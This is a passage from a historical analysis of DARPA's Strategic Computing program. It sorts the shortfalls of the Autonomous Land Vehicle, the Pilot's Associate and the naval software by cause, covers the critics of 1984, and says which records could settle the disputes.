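Almost any failure exposes a gap, so this defense needs a stricter test. A failure is useful if it teaches people something new, they record it well enough for others to use, and somebody acts on it. The Pilot's Associate does fairly well by this standard, because the Army's helicopter designers applied its lessons. The land vehicle does less well, because few researchers used it after DARPA turned it into a test bed. DARPA did learn to involve the Army from the beginning, however, and the two shared the cost of a later program for unmanned ground vehicles.

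DARPA published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988. This also counts against the defense that failures are valuable for their lessons, because an agency that believes this should want people to read about its failures. Roland and Shiman urged Congress to require a proper review of projects on this scale.

DARPA's desert races show how a public failure can be useful. No vehicle lasted 30 minutes in the 2004 race, but five finished in 2005. The first result was public, and the teams knew they would face much the same task again. The land vehicle, by contrast, could pass its demonstrations while many of its failures appeared only in engineers' reports.

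### The critics of 1984

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a 1981 electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war. From 1984 the group argued that artificial intelligence programs would act wrongly in situations their designers had not foreseen, and that better hardware would not fix this. Parnas made a related argument about missile defense in 1985. According to Roland and Shiman, the group also asked who would write a robot's rules of engagement, and what computer would recognize friendly soldiers or children in the robot's path.

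The group was campaigning against military uses of computers, so it had reason to stress the dangers. But computer scientists had a strong reason to keep quiet. DARPA was the largest single source of funding for American computer science, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), an assessment in the profession's main journal. Roland and Shiman found that many researchers doubted the program's promises but welcomed its money, and seemed to regard the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. Their public silence is therefore weak evidence that they believed in the plan.

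In 1984 the critics were making a prediction, with little to judge except plans. This limited what they could know, but they did not fit their explanation to the results. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped found the field of expert systems, later conceded that the first generation of these systems had proved narrow, brittle and isolated. His concession is more credible because he had urged Congress in 1983 to fund such work through DARPA.

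The documented faults support a milder version of the group's argument. Most involved foreseeable situations. Any experienced fighter pilot could have told the designers that pilots sometimes attack and defend at the same time, and naval officers knew that ships of the same class carry different equipment. Better specifications would have prevented some of these faults. The group's broader claim remained largely untested, because none of the trials pitted the software against a real enemy who was trying to mislead it.

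Two members of the Defense Science Board's panel had also raised doubts in 1984. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, was concerned about specification. He thought the military needed "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to ..." more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for a major line of IBM computers, was concerned about capability and worried that young scientists would waste years on problems that were not yet ready to be solved.

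### Ten shortfalls sorted by cause

These explanations compete less once they are applied to particular faults. Two questions help to sort them:

1. If every component had performed as its makers stated, would the users have had what they needed?
2. Could the tests that people actually ran have revealed the fault?

If the answer to the first question is yes, a component fell short, and the cause is capability. If it is no, either the makers specified the wrong thing, the components worked separately but not together, or there was no customer for the result. The second question tests for weak validation, which is the main cause when the builders had no good way to find out whether a fault existed.

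| Program | Shortfall | Enough if all parts worked? | Could tests reveal it? | Main cause | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Vision failed in low sun and shadow | Disputed | Yes, on ordinary days | Capability | Engineers' reports; similar trouble at Carnegie Mellon | Medium |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Nobody knew how often it would fail on unfamiliar roads | Unknown | No | Validation | Demonstrations on a familiar site, with no required failure count | High |
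| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Little university software reached the vehicle | No | Yes | Integration | Late contracts and incompatible computers | Medium |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | The Army did not want the result | No | No | Lack of a customer | No Army requirement for robotic combat vehicles | High |
| Pilot's Associate | It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight | Yes | Yes | Capability | The 1988 demonstration; later gains from faster machines and rewritten software | High |
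| Pilot's Associate | Its planners gave conflicting advice | No | Yes, once connected | Integration | Lockheed's team had to add a shared network of plans and goals | Medium |
| Pilot's Associate | A display hid the pilot's own missile during an attack | No | Yes, in the replay | Specification | Rouse and Hammer found no rule for attacking and defending at once | High |
| FRESH | It treated ships of one class as identical | No | Yes, in daily use | Specification | Sherwood's account of the Navy's equipment records | Medium |
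| *Carl Vinson* software | It could not keep up with events | Yes | Yes | Capability | Use at sea; budget cuts delayed faster computers | Medium |
| *Carl Vinson* software | Its developers tested it on invented data | Unknown | Not in their laboratory | Validation | Secrecy rules kept the real data from them | Medium |

Capability is the main cause of three of the ten faults in the table, but it may not have caused 30 percent of all faults, because the table contains only those that somebody noticed and wrote down. A slow program is easy to notice, but Rouse and Hammer found the missing rule about the two missiles only because a pilot questioned what he saw. Missing requirements therefore probably account for a larger share of all faults than of those in the table.

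The faults also differ in importance. The land vehicle could not have served as a scout without much better vision, no matter how well DARPA had written its requirements, whereas the display that hid the missile mainly needed a better rule.

### Low sun and other hard cases

The yearly milestones did not mention light, so the vision software's failures in low sun could be attributed to weak capability or to an unstated requirement. If "follow the road" meant in any daylight, the software failed to do what its makers had promised. If it meant only in good light, the software did its job and the specification was wrong, because combat also happens in poor light.

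The fault itself is better described as a lack of capability than a missing requirement. The engineers already knew about the glare, and a written requirement from DARPA would not have told them how to remove it. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had sought out difficult lighting, had not fully solved the problem either.

A written requirement would still have told the Army what it was getting. Suppose tests had shown that the vehicle could see reliably only when the sun stood at least 30 degrees above the horizon. Denver lies at a latitude of about 39.7 degrees, and on the shortest day of the year the sun is 23.4 degrees south of the equator. Its height at noon is then:

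90 − 39.7 − 23.4 = 26.9 degrees

In central Europe, at a latitude of 50 degrees, the noon sun would reach only 16.6 degrees on the winter solstice, so the vehicle could not work there at any time that day. An officer who knew the minimum sun angle could see at once that the vehicle was useless in winter, which was hard to learn from a successful run in June.

The conflicting advice in the Pilot's Associate is hard to classify for another reason. The fault lay in how the planners worked together, but one could also say that nobody had specified what they should do when fuel and safety conflicted. Brachman and colleagues argue that the pieces of software in such systems must agree in their beliefs and intentions as well as be connected. On this view, some integration faults are gaps in the specification of the whole machine. The incompatible computers at Martin Marietta were a simpler problem,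 which engineers could solve without deciding what good judgment was.

The lack of a customer is the least certain cause of failure. Roland and Shiman stress that the naval programs had close support from their users and did well, while the land vehicle had little support and became a costly project of little use. But the Air Force gave the Pilot's Associate money and close attention, and still no such system had entered operational use by the end of the 1990s. A committed customer can explain what it needs and notice when a machine doesn't provide it, but it can't supply a missing technology. The Army's indifference probably harmed the land vehicle's specification more than its vision system, because no scout unit was pressing the builders to define a useful report.

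### Records that could settle the disagreements

Engineers could most easily distinguish between Lizza's two explanations for the Pilot's Associate's shortfalls by running working copies of the 1988 design and the more conservative 1992 design through the same missions on equally fast computers. If the 1988 design gave clearly better advice, DARPA's order probably caused much of the shortfall. If both designs misread the pilot's intentions equally often, missing technology would be the better explanation.

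For the land vehicle, the most useful record would be a log of the 400 tests before the June 1986 demonstration, with the time, weather, software version and result of each. Failures that clustered when the sun was low, under every software version, would point to weak capability. If failures dropped sharply whenever the engineers installed a program from a university, that would suggest the slow transfer of research was a larger cause.

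The Navy's files might show which ship FRESH recommended in each case, which one the staff sent, and why. Such records would show whether officers followed the advice because it was good or often had to correct it. For all three programs, dated drafts of the requirements would let a historian tell whether the builders overlooked a condition or knew about it and left it out because they could not meet it.

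Some of these records may survive. Roland and Shiman never gained complete access to DARPA's files, and most of their requests for its electronic mail met with laughter. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees than from the agency.
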